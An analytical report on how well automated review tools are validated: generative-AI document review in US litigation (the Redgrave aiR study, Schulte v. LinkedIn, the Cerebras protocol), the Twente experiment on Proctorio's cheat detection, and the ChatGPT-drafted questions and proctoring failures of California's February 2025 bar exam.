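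The expert found only 73 relevant documents in the sample, so the recall figures are imprecise. The published percentages are consistent with aiR finding 64 of the 73 and the human team finding 47. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 93% for aiR and about 53% to 74% for the team. The intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

After the blind round, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked not relevant but aiR had flagged, this time with aiR's reasons and quotations in view. He changed ten labels to relevant. If the study had counted those changes, aiR's recall would have risen only to about 89%, but its precision would have risen from 29% to about 34%.

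Keeling presents the ten changes as a benefit because aiR drew the expert's attention to documents he had missed. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, is more sceptical and notes that the expert moved another six documents to "borderline". Nobody showed him aiR's reasons for rejecting documents he had called relevant, so he had no chance to change his mind about those. No second expert judged whether the ten changes were right, so he may have corrected real mistakes or just found aiR's reasons persuasive.

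Cameron proposes running the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert above the first. This would be a useful test, and aiR already produces the counterarguments it would need. Testers could show one group of experts the tool's reasons for its answer and another group its reasons against, then compare how often each group changes its labels. If weak arguments changed as many labels as strong ones, the second look that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend would do more harm than good.

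aiR saves labour, but less than the table suggests. At 29% precision and 88% recall, it would have flagged roughly 9,900 of the 45,004 documents, and the 18 hours can hardly include reading them. If the producing party wants a person to read each one before handing it over, at one document a minute, that would add about 165 hours and bring the total to 84% below the human team's hours instead of 98%.

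The comparison also depends on how good the human team was. The team's own check of the documents it discarded had suggested that it missed nothing. Cameron explains that when reviewers wrongly rejected a document, the active-learning software trained on that label, so the mistake could spread. By his account, Keeling and colleagues accept that the 64% describes this team and set-up, not active learning in general. He concludes that the study shows aiR doing better than one traditional review, which doesn't establish that it beats the traditional method.

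### Who paid for the study

Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, the download page for the Redgrave study, calls the study independent, as does the headline of Keeling's article. Neither page names a funder.

The e-discovery company Cimplifi stored the data and supplied the human reviewers, who did not know they were part of a study. Cimplifi's announcement, *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), describes the company as a neutral participant and does not disclose who paid for the study. The announcement also advertises Cimplifi's AI-assisted reviews.

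None of this shows that Relativity paid. Redgrave may have covered the costs itself, since a law firm that advises on discovery benefits from knowing which tools work. Keeling told Vanderbilt Law School, in *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, that his team tests generative AI sometimes alone and sometimes with vendors. Readers need to know which it was this time, because a paying vendor might have been able to block publication of a bad result. The blind labels protect the study's figures from bias but would not have prevented that.

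The relationship between the two Redgrave firms is also unclear. Redgrave Data co-wrote *Beyond the Bar* with Relativity, and Redgrave LLP ran the 2026 comparison. The studies have no author in common, but the firms share a name, and neither Keeling's article nor Relativity's page mentions Redgrave Data. Until one of the firms explains their relationship, it would be unwise to count the second study as independent confirmation of the first.

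The same small group also supplied the main argument for testing generative AI the same way as older review software. Tara Emory and Jeremy Pickens of Redgrave Data, who co-wrote *Beyond the Bar*, wrote the *TAR 1 Reference Model* with Wilzette Louis in 2024. They argue that a language model is a new engine inside the existing TAR process, so the existing sampling methods still apply. Ahmadia and colleagues build on that argument, and the Redgrave LLP study adopts the model as its framework. The statistical part of the argument is sound, because the formula for recall is the same whichever software made the decisions.

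### LinkedIn's undisclosed error rates

Courts began to address the question in the summer of 2026. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (No. 22-cv-00237, Northern District of California), a proposed antitrust class action, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that aiR would make the final decisions about relevance. LinkedIn would first run 25 keyword searches over the files of 19 people, and aiR would review only the documents they found. People would then check samples of aiR's decisions.

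The plaintiffs wanted aiR to review all the files. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these requests on 30 June.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) sets out Beeler's two reasons for letting LinkedIn withhold the figures. First, the parties' agreed rules for electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose only whether it would use TAR, and LinkedIn had already told the plaintiffs more. Second, Beeler required the plaintiffs to show a specific deficiency first, the rule that Weiner and Backhouse favour. The plaintiffs pointed to the number of documents involved, which Beeler held was not enough.

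She ruled similarly on the keyword searches. Feeding several terabytes of files into aiR would have been expensive, and the plaintiffs had not argued that LinkedIn's search terms were too narrow. She told the two sides to discuss the terms. As in *Broiler Chicken*, a test that starts after the keyword searches would not count the documents those searches removed.

DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. The acceptance was largely tacit, because neither the plaintiffs nor Beeler questioned that use. In *When the Court Doesn't Blink*, Traylor treats the lack of debate as the interesting part of the ruling. Traylor works for Relativity and is one of the three people who wrote both of its papers. But the ruling is weak support for the product, because nobody argued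 the question and Beeler did not assess aiR's accuracy. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that her order does not bind other courts.

Treating aiR as ordinary TAR has a drawback in this case. Berman and colleagues point out that aiR would determine relevance itself instead of passing documents to a lawyer, so LinkedIn's lawyers would see only samples of its decisions. The measured error rate matters more when people read fewer documents, but LinkedIn did not have to disclose it, and the plaintiffs could not estimate recall from a promise that someone was checking samples.

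Beeler's position is easier to defend as a matter of contract, because the plaintiffs had agreed to rules that did not mention error rates and then asked the court for more than they had negotiated. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want validation figures to require them in the protocol from the start.

### A 3% ceiling

The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* (No. 4:25-cv-09361), in the same district, did just that. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered their agreed order on 7 July 2026, a week after Beeler's decision. Twigger explains in the podcast episode *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the order sets separate rules for keyword searches, TAR and generative AI review. A side that uses generative AI must document its process, keep an audit trail and have a person confirm each privilege decision. It must also give the other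 side its prompts and send marked-up copies when it changes them.

Relativity's staff and many defence lawyers prefer to keep prompts private. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that a prompt can reveal a lawyer's analysis of the case, and that fear of disclosure could discourage firms from using the tools. Berman and colleagues advise clients to label prompts as protected legal work, though courts have not yet settled whether prompts are protected.

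An opponent has good reason to want the prompts. A prompt contains the definition of relevance, so the opponent can see immediately if that definition is too narrow. In *FTC v. Uber*, the court had to order a sample of 300 rejected documents to check for the same problem.

The *Cerebras* order also requires a log of prompt revisions, which can show how many attempts the lawyers needed. Suppose they try twenty prompts, each with a true recall of 70%, and score them all on one sample with 50 relevant documents. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would average about 82% by luck alone. Real prompts tend to miss many of the same documents, so luck would raise the best score by less. Testing the chosen prompt on a new sample, as Ahmadia and colleagues recommend, would remove this bias.

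The order is much weaker on the passing score. It requires a sample of the documents that the AI rejected, with 95% confidence, and allows at most 3% of the rejected documents to be relevant (the elusion rate), according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The article's opening summary lists no minimum recall. Without one, a review could miss a large share of the relevant documents and still pass.

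For example, a collection of 1,000,000 documents might contain 50,000 relevant ones (5%). The tool flags 40,000 documents and discards the other 960,000. If 3% of the discarded documents are relevant, the tool has missed 28,800 relevant documents and found 21,200. It passes with a recall of 42%.

In general, if N is the number of documents in the collection, p the share that is relevant, U the number discarded and e the elusion rate, then

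recall = 1 − (e × U) ÷ (p × N)

With the elusion rate fixed at 3%, recall therefore depends heavily on prevalence. These examples all use a collection of 1,000,000:

| Relevant documents | Discarded | Missed at 3% elusion | Recall | Elusion rate needed for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 960,000 | 28,800 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 900,000 | 27,000 | 73% | 2.2% |
| 250,000 (25%) | 720,000 | 21,600 | 91% | 6.9% |

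If fewer than 3% of the documents are relevant, a tool that finds nothing will pass. It discards the whole collection, so its elusion rate equals the prevalence. In a collection that is 2% relevant, its elusion rate is 2% and its recall is zero.

In the Redgrave study, the human team had an elusion rate of 3% and a recall of 64%. On the rounded elusion figure, it would just have met the *Cerebras* ceiling while missing more than a third of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which only 2% of the collection is relevant, so a review with a recall of 67% still has an elusion rate of 0.67%.

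The 95% confidence level does not solve this, because it accounts only for chance in the sampling. Under a rule of thumb in the same article, if a sample of 100 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is at most 3%. In the 5% example above, a 3% elusion rate could still mean that more than half of the relevant documents were missed.

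Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* nevertheless presents the order as a new benchmark, and the order's disclosure rules may deserve that description. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts them with *Schulte*, since the parties in *Cerebras* agreed to hand over the prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. With enough of those figures, an opponent can calculate recall and object to a poor result, but the review would still have met the agreed elusion ceiling.

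Requiring a minimum recall would close the gap, and checking it need not be expensive. In the 5% example, a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection would contain about 50 relevant ones. The tool would have found about 21 of them, so estimated recall would be 42%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise but enough to show that the review fell well short of 70%.

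## Online proctoring: industry standards and an independent experiment

To find out what a document review missed, a lawyer can read a sample of the documents that the software rejected. Exam recordings are harder to check this way. An unflagged recording may show an honest student or one who cheated out of the camera's view, and a reviewer often can't tell which. To measure recall, testers therefore have to tell some people to cheat, so that they know in advance who the cheaters are.

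### How the software flags students

Online proctoring software monitors people taking exams at home through their own cameras, microphones and computers. In some services a person also watches live, while in others the software marks suspicious moments in the recording for someone to review later. The ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional association for computing, describes systems that track students' eyes to guess whether they are looking at a forbidden device.

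Proctorio, a widely used product, runs as an extension to the Chrome browser. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) explains how it scores students. The software measures behaviour such as sound levels, head and eye movements, and whether a student leaves the exam page, then weights and combines these measurements into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. Proctorio also counts "abnormalities", where a student's behaviour differs from the group's average, so whether a behaviour is abnormal depends on the class.

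Teachers choose the weights and the sensitivity, and they can change both after the exam. A university can therefore decide what counts as suspicious once it has seen the scores.

Proctorio leaves all decisions about cheating to the institution, according to a company statement quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group. But many institutions don't seem to look at the evidence. EFF cites research by ProctorU, a competitor, which found that only about 10% of faculty members review the video when the software flags a student. ProctorU had a reason to stress the problem, because it released this figure while announcing the end of its AI-only service, but an audit at the University of Iowa also found that only 14% of faculty members were analysing the results they received.

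Unreviewed flags can do harm. If teachers ignore them, the software catches nobody, however accurate it is, and if teachers act on them without watching the video, they falsely accuse every student who was flagged by mistake.

### Deterrence, detection and false accusation

In a letter to US senators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that university leaders were doing everything they could to protect the credibility of their institutions as teaching moved online. That explains why universities want proctoring, but it doesn't show that proctoring works well.

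Most of the published evidence concerns deterrence. Bergmans and colleagues summarise several studies that compare exam scores with and without proctoring. Dendir and Maxwell found that average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after the courses adopted a proctoring tool in 2018. In a study of 147 students by Alessio and colleagues, those without a proctor scored 14% higher and took twice as long. Vazquez and colleagues found smaller gaps, with unproctored students scoring 5% higher than students with a web-based proctor on one exam and 0.8% higher on the next.

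Lower scores on proctored tests could mean that proctoring deters cheating, but there are other explanations. Hylton and colleagues found a gap of only 3% and attributed it to anxiety about being watched. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, 30% of participants withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one, so the two groups that finished may have differed.

Even a clear deterrent effect would not show that the software detects cheating. A camera that recorded nothing could lower scores just as much if students believed it was recording. Testing detection requires students known to have cheated, so that researchers can measure recall, the share of cheaters the software flags. To measure how often it wrongly flags honest students, researchers need students known to be honest, preferably many and from different groups.

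If proctoring deters most cheaters, honest students will account for a larger share of the remaining flags, making false accusations a bigger part of the problem.

### The Twente experiment

Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested detection and false flags together. They recruited 30 volunteers from the university's 720 computer science undergraduates and paid them as teaching assistants. The volunteers took a test written for the experiment, which covered a first-year course they had already completed.

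The researchers told six students to cheat and five to act nervously, to see whether nervousness triggered false flags. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. The researchers asked the cheaters to concentrate on technical methods, but let them choose their own and discuss them with one another.

With its default settings, Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters and none of the 24 honest students, including the nervous ones. No score reached 60, and the two highest belonged to honest students.

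Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student, without knowing who had been told to cheat. They caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

The human reviewers could see Proctorio's results, and the suspicion level determined how closely they looked. They watched the full recording if the level was above 30, watched only the peaks if it was between 21 and 30, and spot-checked the recording if it was 20 or lower. Three of the six cheaters scored 25 or less, so nobody had to watch their recordings in full. The human check therefore partly tested the software's ranking. The reviewers also said that full recordings were so boring to watch that they all ended up clicking through the highlights.

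Bergmans and colleagues published every score, so readers can try other rules for flagging. They also created two stricter settings, one giving more weight to sound and the other to typing. Some students had to restart the test, so the table below counts a student as flagged if any attempt reached the threshold.

| Rule | Cheaters flagged (of 6) | Honest students flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 60 or more | 0 | 0 |
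| Default settings, 36 or more | 3 | 6 |
| Either of the stricter settings, 60 or more | 3 | 3 |

The finding that no cheater was flagged thus depends on the default settings and the threshold for a high score. A teacher who reviewed every medium score would have looked at three of the cheaters and six honest students.

The stricter settings look better than they would in practice, because the researchers designed them to catch students they already knew were cheating. They also tried to build a separate setting for each of the six cheaters, but for three of them, no setting could raise the score into the top fifth, which Eindhoven University of Technology recommends always reviewing by hand. Two of the cheaters who did reach the top fifth under a stricter setting had already got past the human reviewer.

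### What six cheaters can prove

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's sensitivity, or recall, is "very close to zero". Six cases are too few to support that. If the software detects a share s of such cheaters, the chance that it misses all six is

(1 − s)⁶

If the true recall were 50%, the chance of missing all six cheaters would be under 2%, so the experiment is good evidence that the default settings would miss most cheaters like these. At 30%, the chance is about 12%, so six misses would not be surprising. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only a recall above about 39%. To show that recall is at most 5%, the researchers would have needed 59 cheaters, all of them missed.

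The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the six as independent. They talked to each other and mostly chose similar approaches, so one weakness in the software could explain several of the misses.

The absence of false flags is also weak evidence. Zero out of 24 is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 12%. At that rate, more than 100 of 1,000 honest students taking an exam would be wrongly flagged.

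The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many students cheat. A fifth of the students in the experiment were cheating, probably far more than in most exams. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students cheat and that the software performs as it did under the stricter settings, flagging half of the cheaters and an eighth of the honest students. It would flag 25 cheaters and about 119 honest students, so a teacher who accused every flagged student without watching the video would be right only about one time in six.

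The volunteers may also have been unusually hard to catch because they studied computer science, could plan together, and had less reason to be nervous than in a real exam. But the researchers asked for technical methods partly because an earlier informal test had found traditional cheating almost undetectable.

Twente's researchers were independent of Proctorio, but their university had decided early in the pandemic not to rely on online proctoring, and its students were overwhelmingly against it. Volunteers may have wanted the software to fail. That could have made the cheaters try harder, but it can't explain why the software gave its two highest scores to honest students.

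Afterwards, about 75% of the same students considered the product suitable for remote exams, and a clear majority thought it would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues therefore compare proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. They suggest that a person watching a small group live, without recording, would deter cheating equally well, but they didn't test this.

### Proctorio's reply and a later test

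David Lux, a spokesperson for Proctorio, responded to the study by referring Motherboard, Vice's technology section, to three other studies of online proctoring. According to the article, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, none was a controlled experiment, and none tested whether the software catches cheaters. Proctorio could fairly have objected to the study's small sample and unusually skilled cheaters. A larger experiment would best answer both objections, and Proctorio's customer base puts it in a good position to run one.

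Caveon, a test-security company, had trained staff register as ordinary candidates for more than 100 licensing and certification exams in the United States and break the rules according to a script. BriefGlance's *Exam Integrity Crisis* reports that over 90% of the attempts went undetected. This sample is much larger than Twente's, but Caveon benefits when testing organisations worry about security. The figure covers both test centres and remote exams, with similar results in each, so it isn't evidence that remote proctoring works less well than in-person proctoring.

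### Unequal flagging

An overall false-flag rate can hide large differences between groups. Many products use face detection, and if it works less well on darker skin, students with darker skin may get more flags for the same behaviour.

*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) reports results from real university courses. The software was more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for review, and it flagged women with the darkest skin most often. This is stronger evidence than individual complaints because it compares students across whole courses. But researchers don't know who cheated in a real exam, so they can measure unequal flagging more easily than unequal error.

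A Dutch case shows how hard it is to settle the question from one person's experience. A student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had trouble getting through the camera check before an exam and complained that Proctorio's software had not recognised her as a human being. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* addresses her claim. The claim went to the Dutch human rights institute, which concluded in 2023 that the university had shown the software did not disadvantage her, but faulted the university for how it had handled her complaint.

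A convincing test needs many more people than the 24 honest students Twente had in total. If the software wrongly flagged 4% of lighter-skinned students and 8% of darker-skinned ones, researchers would need about 550 honest students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vendors and large universities have enough recordings to run such a comparison, but most outside researchers don't.

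### The committee behind the 2024 standards

Two associations wrote the first industry standards for this kind of monitoring. The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) represents companies that provide tests and related services, and the National College Testing Association (NCTA) represents college testing staff. They published a guide for proctors, *ATP-NCTA Proctoring Best Practices*, in 2015 and began work on the standards in 2018. The pandemic began before they finished, and in 2021 ATP acknowledged that many organisations had urgently needed online proctoring while the standards were still being developed.

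ATP and NCTA's *Operating Procedures for Development of Proctoring Standards* set the rules for the working group. Any member of either association could appoint a representative. Outsiders could apply to represent an interested organisation, but they could vote only if they joined or paid a fee. Each organisation had one vote, and approval required a supermajority, but not unanimity. The boards of both associations then had to adopt the text.

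The same rules list the project's goals, which include helping the testing industry cut costs and "increase profitability". They also forbid participants from singling out a vendor for criticism in a group setting. Competitors who meet to write standards have good legal reasons for such a rule, but the rule would have made it awkward to discuss the Twente results, which concern a single named product.

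The draft of ATP and NCTA's *Assessment Industry Standards and Best Practices for the Online Observation of Tests* lists 46 members of the group, including Lux and one other person from Proctorio. ProctorFree, Honorlock and Examity, which also sell online proctoring, had one member each. The final co-chairs were Mike Murphy, ProctorFree's chief executive, and Rachel Schoenig, who ran a consulting firm. Thirteen members came from colleges and universities, and others came from testing companies, certification bodies and technology firms such as Microsoft. None of the listed employers is a student organisation or civil-rights group.

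John Kleeman, the founder of the assessment company Questionmark, belonged to the group throughout and had previously chaired ATP. In Questionmark's *New standards for best-practice proctoring* (2024), he says that building consensus took three successive sets of chairs and involved most of the major proctoring vendors. The vendors' knowledge was useful, because a group without them might have written requirements that no product could meet. But a requirement to publish detection rates would have exposed the vendors to unflattering comparisons.

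The public could comment on the draft from 1 May to 30 June 2024, according to *NCTA-ATP Standards for Online Observation of Tests* (Crumpler, 2024), a post on another proctoring vendor's website. Under the rules, the comment period had to last at least 60 days and the working group had to consider every comment. But the group also decided which comments were persuasive and was the first to hear any appeal.

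NCTA and ATP published the final standards that autumn, a few months before the failures of California's February 2025 bar exam. Members get the document free, and others pay $19.95.

### What the draft requires

In the public-comment draft, the clauses on policy, AI and contracting for exam bodies and proctoring companies set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-flag rate, and they do not require companies to measure either. The associations may have changed these clauses before publication.

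The draft uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One of its guiding principles is that organisations "should" evaluate their technology and demonstrate that it works as intended before using it in an exam. The principle doesn't specify who should demonstrate this or what counts as working.

The draft sets firmer requirements on bias. A company that uses AI to identify suspicious behaviour must compile evidence that it has trained and tested the system to reduce bias, and the exam body must ask for that evidence. The draft suggests what the evidence might cover, including differences in performance between groups, but it doesn't require a particular measure or an outside tester. A company could therefore comply using a study that it designed, ran and judged itself.

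The draft also requires a person to review any negative outcome that AI recommends. This protects students from false accusations if the reviewer watches the video. It does not help catch cheaters whom the software never flags, because the reviewer receives no recommendation about them. The equivalent in document review would be to check only the documents that the software marked relevant, which measures precision but not recall.

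The associations decided at the outset not to write a "certification standard", which would require its users to obtain certification. Use of the standards is voluntary, though the EU's AI Act separately treats exam monitoring as high-risk. ATP and NCTA do not test products, and working group participants may not automatically claim compliance. NCTA did keep the right to build a paid training and certification programme on the standards, but it would cover proctors, not software.

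There are reasonable arguments against a fixed detection rate. A weekly quiz and a medical licensing exam need different levels of security, and cheating methods change quickly. Kleeman describes proctoring as one of several layers of security, providing some deterrence and some detection. The draft avoids prescribing specific technologies or methods because products change so fast.

These arguments don't apply to requiring vendors to measure and disclose. A standard could leave the passing score to each exam body and still require a vendor to report how many staged cheaters its software caught, how many honest students it flagged and which settings it used. Twente produced those figures with 30 students. Exam bodies could also demand these figures without waiting for a new edition of the standard, since the draft already recommends that contracts cover reporting and performance metrics.

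## The California bar exam of February 2025: one contractor in two roles

In February 2025, the State Bar of California let candidates take its licensing exam at home, as it had during the pandemic. Anyone who wants to practise law in the state must pass this two-day exam, which consists of essays, a practical task and 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar had always bought the multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit that doesn't normally allow their use in remote exams. To offer a remote option, which it wanted mainly to save money, the State Bar needed new questions and a company to run the exam.

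The exam went so badly that California passed a law ordering an audit. The resulting report, the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), is the main account of what happened. The auditor found that the State Bar's statistical consultant, ACS Ventures, had written some of the questions it later analysed. The State Bar had also relied on an assurance from Meazure Learning, which ran the exam, that its own platform would work.

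### How experts check exam questions

ACS employs psychometricians, specialists in measuring knowledge and ability through tests. They check whether an exam's scores are consistent and whether the exam measures what it should.

Before an exam, a content validation panel of lawyers and law teachers reads each question and judges whether it covers the right topic, has one correct answer, suits a new lawyer and treats different groups of candidates fairly. A subject expert then checks the law and edits the wording. The NCBE also pretests every question by including it, unscored, in an earlier exam.

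After the exam, the psychometrician calculates statistics for each question. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answered correctly, so a high figure means an easy question. Discrimination measures how strongly a correct answer correlates with a high score on the whole exam. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition from April 2025, gives targets of 0.30 to 0.80 for difficulty and above 0.10 for discrimination. At least three of the four answer choices should also attract 5% or more of candidates each.

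On one of ACS's criminal law questions, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked as correct and 50% chose another. The question's discrimination was −0.15, so weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to choose the marked answer. A negative value is a sign that the question is flawed or doesn't measure what its author intended.

The exam is scored against its answer key, but statistics can't establish that the key is legally correct. Two questions that performed well in a trial exam in November 2024 later turned out to have possible legal errors.

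### How ACS came to write questions

The NCBE can take up to three years to develop a question. The State Bar signed a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, in August 2024, six months before the exam. The State Bar ordered 35 questions from Kaplan for the November trial, but ACS recommended testing 49, so in September admissions staff asked ACS to write the other 14. In October, staff noticed that the questions they were reusing from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students did not cover several topics, including much of criminal procedure, so they asked ACS for more.

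ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and ran them through ChatGPT. It edited the results for structure but, according to the State Bar of California, did not check them for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. The final exam contained 29 of ACS's questions, 11 of them from the November trial.

ACS's contract covered statistical services and "additional research and advice services", and nobody amended it to cover writing questions. Unlike Kaplan's contract, it had no rules on AI. Admissions staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director, its board or its Committee of Bar Examiners, which oversees the exam. By the time of the audit, nobody at the State Bar could identify who had made the decision.

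### Did ACS approve its own questions?

When the State Bar disclosed ACS's role in April 2025, ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers* reported that two law school administrators had accused the company of a conflict of interest. Martin Pritikin of Purdue Global Law School said ACS had an obvious incentive to paint "a rosy picture" of an exam it had helped to write. Mary Basick of the University of California, Irvine, said that the people who drafted the questions had also determined whether the questions were valid and reliable. The State Bar had recognised this kind of risk with Kaplan, which had to leave the bar-preparation business in California before it could write the exam.

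The charge is too strong for the period before the exam. The State Bar chose the panelists, who reviewed all the questions without knowing who had written them. State Bar staff then gave the final approval. But ACS designed the panel process, trained the panelists and compiled their ratings. The California State Auditor criticises the appearance of influence this created but reports no case of ACS steering a panel.

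The weak independent checks were a bigger problem. The State Bar had no written criteria for choosing its 17 panelists and initially found them through professional contacts. It hired one expert to check the law in all seven subjects, while the NCBE uses 14. He first reviewed 23 of the questions carried over from the trial twelve days before the exam, when he read all 200. He found 60 that needed small corrections and six with possible legal errors, but the State Bar had already printed and uploaded the exam. The State Bar later assured the California Supreme Court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam. This was true, but the review of those 23 questions came too late to change them.

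The California State Auditor also faults the panels for finding problems in only 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed from scoring. This 59% recall means little without knowing what share of the good questions the panels also criticised. Some of the 29 were adequate, and ACS dropped them to reach a planned total. Still, the expert saw 25 of the removed questions in his first review and passed them all after making his own edits.

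The critics have a stronger case about what ACS did after the exam. A rule required ACS to remove all 17 questions with negative discrimination, including six of its own, and it did. It then chose eight more to remove, none of them its own, to get down to 175 scored questions. In criminal law, it dropped a first-year question with a discrimination of 0.04 and kept one of its own with 0.03.

An author should not decide which of its own borderline questions count, and another psychometrician could have made the choice from the same data. There may have been a good reason to spare ACS's questions, because ACS had written them to cover topics that the others missed. Even a random choice of eight would have spared them about a third of the time.

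### What ACS reported about its own questions

The first three rows of this table come from the California State Auditor, who took the figures from ACS's own analysis. The averages for scored questions come from the State Bar of California. The last row follows from those averages and the petition's figures for the removed questions.

| | ACS, written with AI | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
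| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Average discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If ACS's questions had been as good as the others, a gap as large as the one between 45% and 16% would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The auditor described the State Bar's question-tracking data as being of "undetermined reliability", but small errors in the data would not eliminate such a gap.

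The figures show that the 29 questions were worse, but not how much of that was due to ChatGPT. Fourteen of them were on criminal law and procedure, including four of the six that ACS removed, and that subject may have been harder to write for. ACS also worked in a hurry and did no legal check of its own.

Despite its conflict of interest, ACS reported results that were unfavorable to itself. The Committee of Bar Examiners received results broken down by question source in April 2025, before the Supreme Court asked how the AI-written questions had performed. At least on the main comparison, ACS did not present Pritikin's rosy picture. It probably helped that difficulty and discrimination are simple to calculate, so anyone with the candidates' answers can check them.

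ACS had more freedom in deciding what counted as a problem. If a problem means missing at least one of the targets in the petition, 20 of ACS's 29 questions have one, rather than 13. Kaplan's questions and the first-year questions might also look worse by that standard, so the higher count doesn't show that ACS favoured itself.

The petition's comparison of average discrimination is more misleading, because it covers only the scored questions. It leaves out six of ACS's worst questions, which makes ACS's average of 0.18 look close to Kaplan's 0.21. With every question included, ACS's average falls to 0.13, while Kaplan's is about 0.18.

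The State Bar also told the court that the scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, up from 0.87 for all 200. Reliability measures how consistently the questions rank candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. ACS calculated reliability from the same answers it had used to choose which questions to drop, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The justices approved the scoring in May 2025 but remained concerned about how the questions had been drafted, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). They ordered the State Bar to use the NCBE's questions again in July.

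### Meazure Learning's assurances

Meazure Learning is the trading name of the proctoring company ProctorU. The State Bar chose it without first writing down what the exam required or how it would judge the bidders, although new industry standards recommended showing that such technology worked before an exam. When State Bar staff and others tried the platform in August 2024, one person lost the connection while copying and pasting. Meazure said it had fixed the faults, and the State Bar passed this on to the Supreme Court as fact. Meazure also said it had run 25,000 exams over two days without trouble.

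The November trial should have shown whether Meazure's platform was ready for the February exam, but the contract set no performance benchmarks for it. About 4,000 people took part, and the State Bar received roughly 200 emails about freezes, error messages and other problems. Eleven law school deans wrote that Meazure's servers seemed to lack bandwidth. The trial took place a week after the deadline for ordering the NCBE's questions, so the State Bar could no longer fall back on its old exam.

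Meazure blamed the participants' computers and lack of preparation. The State Bar looked at data from individual sessions, which seemed to support this, and then raised the computer requirements and required remote candidates to take a mock exam, which about 99% did. These steps addressed Meazure's explanation but not the deans', because the State Bar never tested the servers itself. It relied on a clause in the contract promising that the platform would be available 99.982% of the time, which would allow about eight seconds of downtime over the 12.5 hours of the exam.

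In a survey after the exam, 53% of nearly 2,700 respondents reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. People with problems may have been more likely to reply, but even if no non-respondent had a crash, about a third of all 4,231 candidates did.

According to the State Bar, Meazure then blamed a server crash at Amazon Web Services. The State Bar found no public report of an outage and said that Meazure had given it no evidence of one. The State Bar sued Meazure in May 2025 and later alleged that internal documents showed Meazure doubting it could run the exam while promising that it could. No court has ruled on this allegation. ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam* reports that Meazure settled in July 2026 and that neither side admitted wrongdoing. The California State Auditor did not interview Meazure or see its internal documents, so the audit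 is better evidence about the State Bar's checks than about why the platform failed.

### Adjusted scores and costs

ACS estimated that about 36% of candidates would have passed without any adjustment. The final pass rate was 65.3%, almost double the rate in the previous four February exams.

The largest increase, 22 percentage points, came from lowering the passing score and estimating marks for blank answers. ACS had recommended a passing score of 560, but the Committee of Bar Examiners proposed 534 because of the technical problems, and the Supreme Court agreed. The lower passing score probably had much more effect than the estimated marks, since only 9% of candidates had marks estimated for blank multiple-choice answers. Using the higher of two graders' marks added 5.4 percentage points, and replacing low marks on the practical task with candidates' essay marks added 1.9.

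Roughly 1,200 more people passed as a result. Some of them would have passed on a working platform, but nobody can say how many. ACS tried to sort candidates by how badly the faults had affected them, but concluded that the data were too unreliable.

The State Bar did not save money on the exam. It cost $5.1 million according to the audit's text, or at least $5.7 million according to the California State Auditor's fact sheet. Two in-person exams had previously cost an average of $7.7 million a year. Refunds and fee waivers also reduced revenue by at least $4 million. Under the settlement, Meazure agreed to pay $5.25 million and waive an unpaid $1.36 million invoice, according to the State Bar of California.

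Meazure has agreed to pay $1.35 million to settle a separate class action by candidates, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*. It also agreed to complete quality checks before it proctors future bar exams, which would again leave it testing its own platform.

### Separating the roles

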